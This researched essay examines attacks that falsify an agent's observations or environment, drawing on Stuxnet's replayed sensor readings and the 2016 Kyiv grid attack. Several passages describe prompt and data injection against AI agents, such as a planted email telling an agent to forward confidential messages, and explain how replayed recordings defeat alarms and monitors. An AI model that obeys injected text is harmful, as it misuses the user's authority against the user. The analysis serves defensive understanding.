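# Attacks that change an agent's environment so that its own rules cause harm

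## How harm can reach an agent through its environment

An environment attack changes what an agent observes, or the world it acts on, and leaves the agent's rules unchanged. An agent is any decision-maker, such as a small industrial computer that runs a pump, an operator following a written procedure, or an AI system that reads a user's email and acts on it. Its policy is the rules or learned behaviour that turn its observations into actions. An attacker who can supply a false observation doesn't need to change the policy, because the agent then causes the harm by following it normally.

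Two older bodies of work help explain how this happens. Safety engineers have studied accidents in which working equipment responded as designed to a wrong reading. Computer security researchers have studied programs that end up using their legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks those permissions. Both accounts apply to AI agents, though imperfectly.

### The loop in a plant and in an AI agent

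The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes industrial control as a loop involving three kinds of device. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the value with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

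Staff supervise the loop through an operator display, a set of screens where they monitor the process and change its targets. The operator is the agent in another loop, reading the screen, deciding what to do, and changing a setting or stopping a machine. On a pipeline or power grid, the equipment may be many kilometres away, so the operator can see its condition only through the display.

An AI agent runs a similar loop in text. It consists of a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, and software that lets the model call tools, which are functions that read files, search the web or send mail. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* sets out the steps. The model receives the user's task, standing instructions from the developer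 and a list of available tools. When the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another tool.

Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix some failing tests in a program. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. Everything the agent learns about the program comes from tool results. If the test tool had wrongly returned three passes at the start, the agent would have had no reason to open the files.

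The controller has a fixed place for the number a level sensor sends, whereas an AI agent's tool results join the user's task and the developer's instructions in a single body of text, the agent context. This difference matters a good deal for security. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of attack to the lack of any enforced boundary inside that text.

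### What an attacker can change

An attacker can make such a loop cause harm by changing the policy, the commands or the environment. Changing the policy means reprogramming the controller or rewriting an AI agent's standing instructions. Changing the commands means sending one's own order to the pump or the breaker without altering the policy. Changing the environment means altering what the policy takes in, without directly changing the policy or the commands. NIST makes the same distinction in its list of possible incidents, which has separate entries for modified software or settings, unauthorised changes to commands, and inaccurate information sent to operators.

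An attacker can change an agent's environment in two ways. One is a false observation, where the reading, screen or tool result no longer matches the world. The other is an altered world state, where the attacker changes the world itself. The observation may then be accurate in what it reports, but a response that is normally safe now causes harm.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, put the case of false tool results into symbols. They treat an agent as a function 𝒜 that takes a query *q* and a state of the environment *e*, which for them consists of tool outputs, and returns a response 𝒜(*q*, *e*). The attacker applies a transformation τ to the environment such that

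𝒜(*q*, τ(*e*)) ≠ 𝒜(*q*, *e*).

𝒜 is the same on both sides. The attacker has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its standing instructions or its internal state.

The inequality means only that the response changes, and a good agent should respond differently when its tools return different results. The main test for identifying harmful cases is whether the action would have been right if the observation had been true. An action is "right" here if it serves the purposes for which the owner runs the agent. If the attacker has altered the world but left the observation accurate, "the observation" must also include what it ordinarily stands for. For example, a gauge reading of 2.5 m ordinarily stands for 2.5 m of water in a sound tank.

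A case is pure when the attacker alters only the environment and the harmful action is one that a true observation could have justified. It is mixed when the attacker also alters the agent's logic or issues commands directly, so that some of the harm comes from actions without such a justification. Reprogramming a controller without falsifying anything is not an environment attack.

Whether an attack changes an agent's policy or its environment can depend on which agent is considered. Suppose an attacker reprograms a controller and sends normal-looking values to the operator's display. The attack changes the controller's policy, but it also changes the operator's environment, so that the operator sees what looks like a healthy plant and leaves it running. The case as a whole is therefore mixed. According to NIST's entry on inaccurate information, attackers may send it to disguise changes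 they have already made or to get operators to take the harmful step themselves. Only the second use can be a pure environment attack.

Attacks on AI agents divide in the same way. In data injection, the agent takes planted text as fact and keeps to the user's task, so its action would have been right if the text had been true. In instruction injection, the agent obeys planted text as a command. If a stranger's email contains the words "forward the confidential messages", the agent can read the email accurately and still be wrong to forward them. This case is mixed because the attacker has in effect issued a command through the channel meant for observations.

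### A tank that overflows with every rule obeyed

A hypothetical tank is 4 m high and has a floor area of 10 square metres. A pump fills it at 0.5 cubic metres a minute, which raises the level by 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 m each minute. The controller's only rule is to run the pump until the level reaches 3 m and then stop it. The water is now at 2.9 m, but the level reading is stuck at 1.9 m.

| Minutes from now | True level | Reading | What should happen | What happens |
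|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 m | 1.9 m | Pump runs | Pump runs |
| 2 | 3.0 m | 1.9 m | Controller stops pump | Pump runs |
| 12 | 3.5 m | 1.9 m | Pump already off | Pump runs |
| 22 | 4.0 m | 1.9 m | Pump already off | Tank overflows |

The controller never breaks its rule. Running the pump would have been right if the tank had held 1.9 m of water, so the action passes the test. The water behaves the same way whether an attacker froze the reading or the gauge jammed by itself, but the first is a pure case of this kind of attack and the second is an accident.

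A float switch at 3.5 m could be wired to cut the pump's power without going through the controller. The water would rise 0.6 m and reach the switch after 12 minutes, with half a metre to spare. The switch works without improving the reading or the rule because it takes its own measurement of the water and acts on it by a separate route, so the attacker would have to defeat that as well. Plants use the same idea in their safety systems, which shut a process down when it passes a limit.

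Small changes to the example move it into other classes. An attacker who raises the stopping level from 3 m to 5 m has changed the policy. One who sends the pump a start order has changed the commands, and if that attacker also freezes the reading so that nobody notices, the case is mixed. An attacker who cuts a hole in the wall at 2.5 m, large enough to let water out as fast as the pump supplies it, has altered the world state. The gauge correctly reads 2.5 m, but the water can never reach the stopping level, so the controller keeps pumping and floods the yard.

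### Leveson: when the controller's picture differs from the process

The overflow involves no wrong rule and, in the attacked version, no broken part. Events like this were long hard to explain because accident models described accidents as chains of failures. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed treating safety as a problem of control. She started from four conditions that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set for controlling any system: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, contain a model of it, and be able to find out its state.

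A controller's model of its process can be as small as the one or two variables in a thermostat, or the single value "level = 1.9 m" in the tank controller. An air traffic controller's model is large and partly in the person's head. Each controller uses its model to choose actions and relies on feedback to keep the model up to date. Leveson argues that accidents most often come from a mismatch between the model and the actual state of the process. The paper gives no count to support "most often", but it lists real cases. In one, software that had no record of the aircraft being on the ground raised the landing gear. In another, a computer that had not registered a landing overrode the pilots' attempts to brake.

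Feedback can mislead operators even when nobody intends it to. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and in other major accidents, operators ordered a valve to move and their panel indicated that it had moved, when it had not. Designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, rather than the valve's actual position. Leveson connects such errors with operators' distance from the machine. Operators who once stood beside a machine could hear it and feel its heat and vibration, but with remote controls they had only the displays that a designer had planned in advance. The general principle, which Leveson takes from systems theory, is that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

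An attacker who falsifies a reading deliberately causes the mismatch that Leveson describes as an accident. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, lists incorrect, missing and delayed feedback among the ways a controller's model goes wrong, and says that the hazard analysis built on the theory does not separate intentional from unintentional causes. The research group Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019) applied the method to a fire sprinkler. In its example, malicious feedback gives the sprinkler's controller a wrong model, so the water starts too late and the building burns. The group's remedy is a separate way to fight the fire, outside the sprinkler's control loop, such as a well-maintained fire extinguisher, which does the same job as the float switch.

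This account explains well how harm can occur when every component works correctly, and it draws attention to the feedback path. It explains less well how an attacker differs from a jammed gauge. Faults occur regardless of their consequences, whereas an attacker picks the reading that matters and the moment when a wrong value does the most damage, and may falsify the backup gauge too. The account also barely covers permission, although an AI agent's problems are often about who was entitled to ask for what.

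### Hardy: the confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" set in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

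The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and used it on the customer's behalf. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, and had no way to mark which authority it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could give only tokens they already held.

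Writers on AI agents have adopted the term "confused deputy". *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to an agent that injected content has steered towards an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injection as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which untrusted content borrows the authority of the human user. This can easily happen with an email inbox, because the agent has permission to read it and anyone can send messages to it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for situations in which the user lacks a permission that the agent holds. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can open the personnel database. This situation involves no outsider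 and no false information in the environment.

Hardy's remedy transfers poorly to language models. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A compiler can keep two authorities apart once its designers give it the means, but an LLM just continues a run of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore argues that designers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but cannot remove it.

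The idea only partly fits the tank example. The controller was a deputy of a sort, because it had access to the pump and whoever froze the gauge did not. But capabilities would not have protected the tank, because the problem was a false reading from a gauge that was authorized to report the level. In Hardy's case nothing was false, but the customer lacked permission to write to the file they named. An AI agent can meet both problems in one email, which may misstate the facts and also ask for something its sender has no right to.

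### Whether the policy was correct

One could object that these policies are not correct, since a rule that floods the yard whenever one gauge sticks looks like a bad rule that the attacker has merely exposed. Leveson's work strongly supports this view. According to the 2026 paper, software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. The 2004 paper describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which every part worked as specified but the specification was wrong. The programmers had been told to make the computer freeze all controls and sound an alarm if any fault appeared. When a signal arrived that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer froze the controls just after catalyst had gone into the reactor and just as the cooling water was beginning to increase. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents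 into the air.

The same criticism can be made of the tank. With the pump running, the level should rise 10 cm in two minutes, so a competent engineer could have written a rule that stops the pump when the reading doesn't change. For AI agents, Choi and colleagues say that the model must not base sensitive decisions on data an attacker can control without proper validation.

The opposing view is that every policy has to trust something. A controller can only infer the true state of the process from measurements. The stopped-reading rule would catch a frozen gauge but miss one that had slipped out of calibration and read a metre low, because that reading would still climb at the proper rate and would reach 3 m just as the water reached the rim. Hardy considered the checks that the compiler might have made on file names and found that each would either block legitimate uses or miss other sensitive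 files. "When the code was written to produce the output it was correct!" he wrote. It became wrong because of a change elsewhere, when the company added the licence. Distrust also has drawbacks. Zhan and colleagues describe a "Grounding Paradox" in AI agents, in which deferring to outside sources makes a model less likely to invent facts but also exposes it to whoever controls those sources.

The test separates two kinds of case but does not settle this dispute. In the English reactor, the oil signal was true, as far as Leveson's account goes, but freezing the controls was still the wrong response, so the fault lay in the rule. In the tank, the response fitted the reading, but the reading was false. Whether the tank's designer should have demanded better evidence depends largely on how difficult or expensive it would have been to get. A float switch is cheap, so the case against that designer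 is strong. The case is much weaker against the designer of an agent that summarises what strangers write on the web, where there may be no independent source to consult. There, it is more natural to criticise whoever gave the agent the power to do serious damage. David C comes to much the same conclusion, that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

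## Stuxnet: recorded readings replayed to a uranium plant

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant near Natanz in the late 2000s. It pushed the plant's centrifuges outside their safe limits while the operator displays continued to show normal operation. The earlier version of Stuxnet recorded the plant's own readings during normal running and played them back during the attack. This was harder to notice than the gauge in the tank example, which stuck at one wrong value.

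Most of what outsiders know about Stuxnet comes from its code, which a Belarusian antivirus company found in 2010. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) combines his analysis of the code with photographs of the control room and knowledge of the enrichment process. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec published their own analysis in the *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended but much weaker evidence of what happened to the machines. Langner concedes that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

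### How centrifuges fail, and what protected them

A gas centrifuge separates lighter uranium from heavier by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin upright cylinder called the rotor. The IR-1 model used at Natanz normally turns about 63,000 times a minute. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so the plant linked 164 of them into a "cascade" of 15 stages, with gas passing from stage to stage.

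The gas has to stay close to a vacuum. If the pressure rises, more gas enters the rotor and strains its wall, and at high enough pressure the gas turns solid. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) gives the normal pressure at the rotor wall as about 20 to 30 torr and the solidification point as about 130 torr. A fivefold rise, to 100 to 150 torr, could reach that point. Solid material would then stick unevenly to the spinning wall, and the rotor could wobble until it wrecked its bearings or struck the casing.

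Too much speed can also tear a rotor apart. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) puts the normal speed of the IR-1's wall at 334 metres a second and the most its aluminium can bear at about 440 to 450. Slowing down is risky too, because the rotor runs above several critical speeds at which it vibrates strongly. It can break each time it passes through them, both on the way down and on the way back up.

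IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that Iran built a protection system to keep the plant running when they did. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor. If the vibration became dangerous, fast valves isolated the machine so that the burst of hot gas from a crash couldn't destroy its neighbours. Isolating several machines in one stage raised the pressure in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve that opened above a set pressure and let gas escape. Operators watched a screen that showed each running centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a grey dot, and maintenance staff replaced the failed machines. Grey dots were so common that they appear in official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008.

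### The pressure attack

The earlier variant used this protection against the plant. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody understood it then. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues think work on it may have begun as early as 2005 (*Stuxnet 0.5*, 2013).

The malware attacked up to six cascades at a time, closing the protective valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each while gas continued to flow in. These valves protect a cascade by isolating a failing centrifuge, but closing them on two-thirds of the centrifuges drives up the pressure in those still connected. The code was written to let the pressure reach about five times normal, though time limits could end an attack sooner.

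The malware recorded 21 seconds of readings before it touched the valves. During the attack, it repeatedly fed that recording to the controller's original program, and the same values reached the displays and alarms. The original program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the equipment. The evidence for the replay is strong because two teams, Langner's and Symantec's, found it in the code. According to the Langner Group (2011), Symantec confirmed a finding that Langner had published in November 2010.

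The exhaust valves should still have released the excess gas. Langner assumes that the attackers interfered with the pressure measurement, so that the valves' small controllers read any pressure as normal and never opened them. Symantec's researchers interpreted the same group of valves as shut-offs that could isolate a stage, whereas the Langner Group argued from control-room footage that most of them were meant to relieve pressure.

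According to Symantec, the malware also blocked attempts to change the valves during an attack, so an operator who became suspicious could have done little from the control room.

### The speed attack

Versions from June 2009 onwards attacked the rotors' drive system rather than the valves. Roughly once a month, the malware took control of the rotors' speed. In one attack it raised the speed by about a third for fifteen minutes, and in the next it took fifty minutes to slow the rotors almost to a standstill and bring them back up. Albright and colleagues calculated that the attack that sped up the rotors might end before they reached the speed at which the metal was certain to fail, but that vibration could still break them.

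The two main analyses differ on what the displays received. Langner says that the speed attack used no recording, and he calls the belief that it did the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his account, the malware suspended the controller's original program, which normally refreshed the stored speeds that a display would read, so the display would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. According to the *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, the malware recorded earlier speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. In either case, staff would have seen normal speeds if they had a display of rotor speed, but Langner could not establish whether they did.

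The operators might have heard the attack, though. Langner points out that experienced staff who took off their ear protection in the hall could have noticed 164 centrifuges slowing nearly to a stop and speeding up again. In Leveson's account, operators lost this sort of direct evidence when they moved from the machine to the control room.

Langner found no attempt to disable the cascade protection system during the speed attack. The system could still isolate broken centrifuges and release excess gas, leaving the staff to wonder why so many machines had failed at once. But the *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* assumes that the suspended program handled emergency shutdown, and infers that operators who noticed something wrong could not have stopped the drives safely.

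### Who acted correctly on a false picture

Stuxnet only partly fits this type of attack. The attackers' code issued the commands that did the damage, and no true reading would have justified closing two-thirds of a cascade or overspeeding its rotors. The actions of the plant's own agents would have been much easier to justify if the replayed readings had been true.

| Attack | Agent | What it observed | What it did |
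|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Original control program | Recorded normal readings | Ran as usual, with its commands cut off |
| Pressure | Exhaust-valve controllers, in Langner's account | Normal pressure, whatever the real value | Kept the valves shut |
| Pressure | Operators | Recorded normal readings | Left the plant running |
| Speed | Original speed program | Nothing, because the malware had suspended it | Nothing |
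| Speed | Cascade protection system | Real vibration | Isolated failing centrifuges |
| Speed | Operators | Normal speeds and many failures | Kept enriching and replaced machines |

The exhaust-valve controllers are the closest match to the tank example. If Langner is right about them, their rule was intact, and keeping the valve shut would have been correct at the pressure they read. The operators pass the test in both attacks, because replacing broken machines and carrying on was a sensible response to centrifuges that had always been prone to breaking.

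The false readings let the attackers come back month after month, because the staff had little reason to suspect the controllers. The malware could also override the plant's commands, but that only protected an attack while it was running. Langner thinks the pressure attack monitored the machines closely and stopped short of wrecking hundreds at once for the same reason, to avoid suspicion, since engineers would have traced a disaster on that scale fairly easily. He thinks the aim was to weaken rotors so that they broke early, often when no attack was running.

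### Why an alarm set on limits misses a recording

A simple alarm compares each reading *y* with a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *H*, and stays silent as long as

*L* ≤ *y* ≤ *H*.

Suppose the attacker records a period of normal running during which the alarm is silent. Every recorded value must then lie between the alarm's limits. If the attacker plays the recording to the alarm in a loop, the alarm receives only these values, so it stays silent however long the loop lasts and whatever the true pressure is.

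Stricter alarm limits hardly help against replayed readings. If an alarm is set at 1.5 times normal pressure and the recording varies between 0.98 and 1.02, the alarm stays silent while the real pressure climbs to 5, because it receives only the recorded values. Lowering the limit to 1.1 changes nothing, and a limit below 1.02 would trigger the alarm during normal operation.

A recording would also get past the rule that stops the tank's pump when the reading doesn't change, because it keeps the small fluctuations of a live sensor. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so even a frozen value would look right to an operator. Methods for detecting replay use the fact that a looped recording repeats exactly and doesn't respond when someone changes the process.

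### How many centrifuges broke

The damage figures come mainly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors tracked uranium at Natanz and counted the centrifuges removed from the halls. The inspectors had no right to ask why Iran was replacing the centrifuges.

Albright and colleagues estimated from IAEA reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Normal breakage could reach 10 per cent a year, so this was more than a year's worth of failures in what was probably a few months. In the section of the plant that took most of the damage, Iran disconnected 11 of 18 cascades between early November and the end of January. Those 11 held 1,804 machines, not all of which had necessarily broken. *Stuxnet, Digital Weapons, and Countdown to Zero Day* (Ryssdal, 2014) excerpts a book by the journalist Kim Zetter, in which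 diplomats put the total at 900 to 1,000 and Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director at the IAEA, offers an "educated guess" of 2,000.

The link between Stuxnet and the centrifuge failures is plausible but circumstantial. A normal running speed written into the code matched the IR-1's almost exactly, and Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Albright and colleagues considered poor manufacturing as another cause, but objected that it would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. However, they could not confirm that the plant used the types of motor drive that the malware looked for. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) later stated without qualification that Stuxnet had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges, but Langner wrote in 2013 that the problems inspectors reported could in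 theory have had a completely different cause.

The evidence that the pressure attack caused damage is weaker. The institute's 2013 analysis suggests that one attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or 18 per cent of them. Up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed during the plant's first phase of operation, but the institute notes that incompetent operation could explain that rate equally well.

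### Whether the delay mattered

Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years. He argues that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have achieved more, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 in operation and another 5,000 in reserve. He thinks the attackers preferred to wear the machines out slowly and leave Iran's engineers doubting their own competence.

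The institute estimated a smaller effect. In a February 2011 update, quoted by the newspaper Dawn, its analysts said that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. They thought the losses might still harm Iran's program. According to the Iran Times, they estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all. With 9,000 already at Natanz, 1,000 lost to routine breakage and 1,000 to Stuxnet, Iran would have materials for only 1,000 to 4,000 more. Langner's reserve is consistent with this, since his figures of 4,000 and 5,000 add up to the same 9,000. His spares were probably machines that were installed but not in use.

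In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) argues that Stuxnet was not a major setback for Iran's nuclear programme, and that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed and may even have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* gives her reasons, which are that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities while the rest of the world relaxed, believing the programme had stalled. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

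A growing stock doesn't prove that there was no delay, because, as Barzashka allows, it might have grown faster without the attack. Albright and colleagues found that the rate of production rose significantly during the months when the centrifuges were failing, but stayed far below what the machines were designed to achieve. It is therefore reasonable to think that the attack slowed expansion in 2010, but two years looks too long as an estimate of lost uranium production. Two years fits the plant's recovery somewhat better, since Albright and Stricker, in *Iran’s Nuclear Program in 2011*, judged that Iran had "largely recovered" about two years after the breakages. The attack might still have delayed Iran's more advanced centrifuges.

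## Kyiv 2016: an attack that relied on operators restoring power

On 17 December 2016, malicious software opened circuit breakers at a substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city. The blackout lasted about 75 minutes, according to the Slovak security company ESET (2017), which analysed the software. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the US industrial security company Dragos, later argued that the attackers also intended the operators to damage their own equipment by switching the power back on.

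If Slowik is right, the Kyiv attack depended on the staff restoring power as they would after any blackout, unlike the attack at Natanz, where false readings gave the staff no reason to act.

### The blackout

A year earlier, in December 2015, hackers had taken over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and opened breakers remotely, leaving more than 225,000 customers without electricity for up to six hours, according to Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017). In 2016 software operated the breakers. Lee and Conway estimate in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that the attackers could now do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes.

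ESET named the malware Industroyer, and Dragos named it CrashOverride. MITRE's *2016 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, attributes the attack to the Sandworm Team. Salazar, Castro and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Industroyers* (2024), link that group to Russian military intelligence and say that a fifth of Kyiv lost power. They and Dragos describe the target as part of the transmission network, which carries electricity over long distances at high voltage, but MITRE's entry refers to distribution substations, which serve customers more directly.

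A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt a very large current. Opening it cuts off the line, and closing it restores the flow. Dragos found that the malware could reopen a breaker whenever an operator tried to close it from the control room. The company would then have to send a crew to the substation, and the crew would probably cut the substation's communications and operate the equipment by hand. Dragos thought this could mean an outage of a few hours. Power returned to Kyiv sooner than that, and manual switching is a likely explanation, although Dragos was describing what the malware could cause rather than what crews did that night.

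The attackers also set the malware to wipe the computers that communicated with the substation's equipment. This would stop the computers from starting and delete the equipment's configuration files. A second tool was meant to disable the substation's protective relays, using a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in 2015. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, found that this tool was useless because a programming error sent its messages to the wrong addresses.

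### What a protective relay does

A protective relay measures the current or voltage on a line, transformer or other equipment. If it detects a fault, such as a short circuit, it signals breakers to open and isolate the faulty section, usually within a fraction of a second. MITRE's *Loss of Protection* notes that many faults develop too quickly for a person to react, and that losing the protection can damage equipment, cause long disruptions and endanger workers.

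The heat that a current *I* produces in a conductor of resistance *R* over a time *t* is

*I*² × *R* × *t*.

A short circuit that draws ten times the normal current through a line heats it 100 times as fast as usual. If a relay stops the current after a tenth of a second, the line has received as much heat as in ten seconds of normal running. If the current flows for a minute, the line receives 100 minutes' worth of heat and has very little time to cool.

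Switching a line back on is one of the times when a relay matters most, because whatever caused the outage may still be there, or someone may have left the equipment connected incorrectly. Closing a breaker onto a fault usually does little harm if the relay is working, since it opens the breaker again almost at once. If the relay is disabled, the current keeps flowing until another protective device stops it or the equipment fails. A line could still run safely with a disabled relay as long as no fault or surge occurred.

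### Slowik's argument from the order of events

Analysts at first thought the relay tool was meant to worsen the blackout. In 2017, Dragos, which had not obtained a copy of the tool, suggested that disabling relays could spread the disconnection to more lines and substations. In a 2018 paper, Slowik treated the tool as a way to hinder recovery by denying operators control. In 2019, in a second paper for Dragos, he argued that the attackers were probably trying to cause physical damage.

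The argument depends on the order of the steps. In Dragos's summary, cutting the power was an initial step and disabling the protection was the final phase. By then the breakers would be open and the lines dead. A dead line carries no fault current, so disabling its relay makes no difference until someone restores the power. Slowik concluded that the attackers were preparing for operators to do so.

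Operators who found the breakers open would hurry to close them. With their computers wiped, they would have to do this without a proper view of the substation and might not know the relays had stopped working. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, Slowik thought a surge could then have reached the transmission equipment with nothing to cut it off. Repairs might have kept the power off for months. In 2017, Dragos had expected even an attack on several sites to cause outages of only hours or a few days.

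| Step | Purpose, in Slowik's account | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the breakers | Cut the power and make operators restore it | A blackout of about 75 minutes |
| Wipe the computers | Deprive operators of their view and remote control | The timer was set for two hours after the attack began |
| Disable the relays | Remove protection before the power returned | The tool failed |
| Wait for operators to close the breakers | Damage the equipment | Power returned with the relays unaffected by the tool |

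### The restoration procedure as the policy

The agents in this account are people, and their policy is the procedure for restoring power. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, notes that most transmission and distribution utilities have developed restoration plans and sequences. Operators also train for this work, and *Relays* (2025), a course by the US grid operator PJM, covers what they should do after a relay has operated. An attacker could therefore predict roughly what the staff would do without controlling them.

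The attackers also had a recent example of operators restoring power. Lee and Conway attribute the 2015 recovery largely to Ukrainian operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. That skill limited the harm in 2015, but in Slowik's account it would have made the 2016 attack more harmful, because the faster the operators restored power, the less time they would have had to discover that the protection was gone.

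The plan was only partly an environment attack. The malware caused the blackout by ordering the breakers to open, which did not require any operator or relay to make a decision on false information. The damage that Slowik infers would have depended on operators closing the breakers, which would have been right if the relays had been working, as a restoration procedure normally assumes. The operators need not have seen any false readings, because the breakers really were open and the lines really were dead. The attackers would have changed the condition of the substation behind those readings, much as the hole in the tank's wall changed what a level of 2.5 m meant.

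Dragos suggested in 2017 that one part of the malware might also falsify the operators' displays, so that open breakers appeared closed. Dragos did not have that part and relied on ESET's analysis. Slowik in 2018, and later Salazar and colleagues, interpreted that part as another way to operate the breakers, so there is little reason to think that false readings played a role in Kyiv.

Dragos also described how the malware could exploit the relays' own rules, but did not claim that this had happened. If the malware kept switching a breaker open and closed, automatic protection would isolate the substation from the grid. Isolation normally keeps a local problem from spreading, but here it would take the substation out of service. The relays would be responding correctly to a real disturbance that the attacker had created.

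The procedure was arguably not sound, because operators should confirm that protection is working before they energise a line. Many would probably refuse to go ahead without it, since MITRE notes that strict policies on protection can lead operators to shut a process down when they discover its loss. The plan would have worked only if the operators did not notice that the relays were disabled. Wiping the computers would have made that more likely, but a crew at the substation might still have seen that the relays were not responding.

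The check also takes time while homes and hospitals are without power, and after an ordinary blackout operators have little reason to suspect that someone has disabled every relay. Lee and Conway recommend that operators who detect an intruder's activity at a substation stop planned maintenance and operate more cautiously until they have verified that the equipment is sound. Operators can do this only if they recognise the blackout as an attack. In another paper, Dragos warns that dangerous conditions can arise when staff restore a process without understanding, or even knowing, that someone has compromised it.

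### Evidence for the attackers' intent

Slowik inferred this plan from the attackers' tools and the order in which they meant to use them. No published statement or document from the attackers confirms it. The relay tool is the best evidence, because it is hard to see what else the attackers would gain by disabling protection on lines they had already cut off. But Slowik's earlier explanation, that they wanted to hinder recovery, remains possible, because the relays also helped operators control the substation.

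The timing of the wiping fits the plan less well. If the blackout began when the malware started work, the operators restored power about 45 minutes before the two-hour timer ran out and the malware wiped their computers. The attackers may have expected a longer blackout. Recovery had taken up to six hours in 2015, and SecurityWeek reports that in 2016 the attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended.

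Salazar and colleagues ran parts of Industroyer and recorded the commands it sent, whereas earlier reports had relied mostly on reading the code. They ran it in an isolated virtual network that imitated a control room, substations and the devices inside them. They also tested the malware on real substation devices from two manufacturers.

Most of the parts that attacked equipment began by shutting out the legitimate control software so that it could not override them. This partly closes the gap in Slowik's timeline, because operators who lost that software would probably have lost their remote view of the affected equipment as soon as the attack began, well before any wiping. The researchers also concluded that deleting the configuration files would prevent remote control of the breakers and force staff to reconnect them manually, as Slowik describes.

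One part of the malware also switched breakers open and closed in quick succession. Salazar and colleagues think this may have been meant to damage the breakers or the equipment connected to them. Such damage would come directly from the malware's commands, so the switching is stronger evidence for Slowik's view that the attackers wanted physical damage than for his view that they planned to cause it through operators restoring power.

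The researchers could not answer the main question with their experiments because the samples they ran did not include the relay tool. They also lacked the configuration files that specified which equipment to attack and, in some cases, what to do to it, so they could not establish whether the attackers had used the rapid switching in Kyiv or had only opened the breakers and left them open.

ESET reports that many security researchers thought the whole attack was a large-scale test, because the blackout was so minor compared with the sophistication of the malware. Dragos said in 2017 that much of it looked like a proof of concept. Consistent with this, Salazar and colleagues found that the part of the malware they tried on real devices worked reliably with only one manufacturer's equipment, and only when that equipment was in a testing mode. They suggest that the attackers had either configured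 the malware for a laboratory or knew that the substation had left a device in that mode. However, the attackers tried to disrupt many systems, which suggests that the blackout was small because much of the attack failed, rather than because it was only a test.

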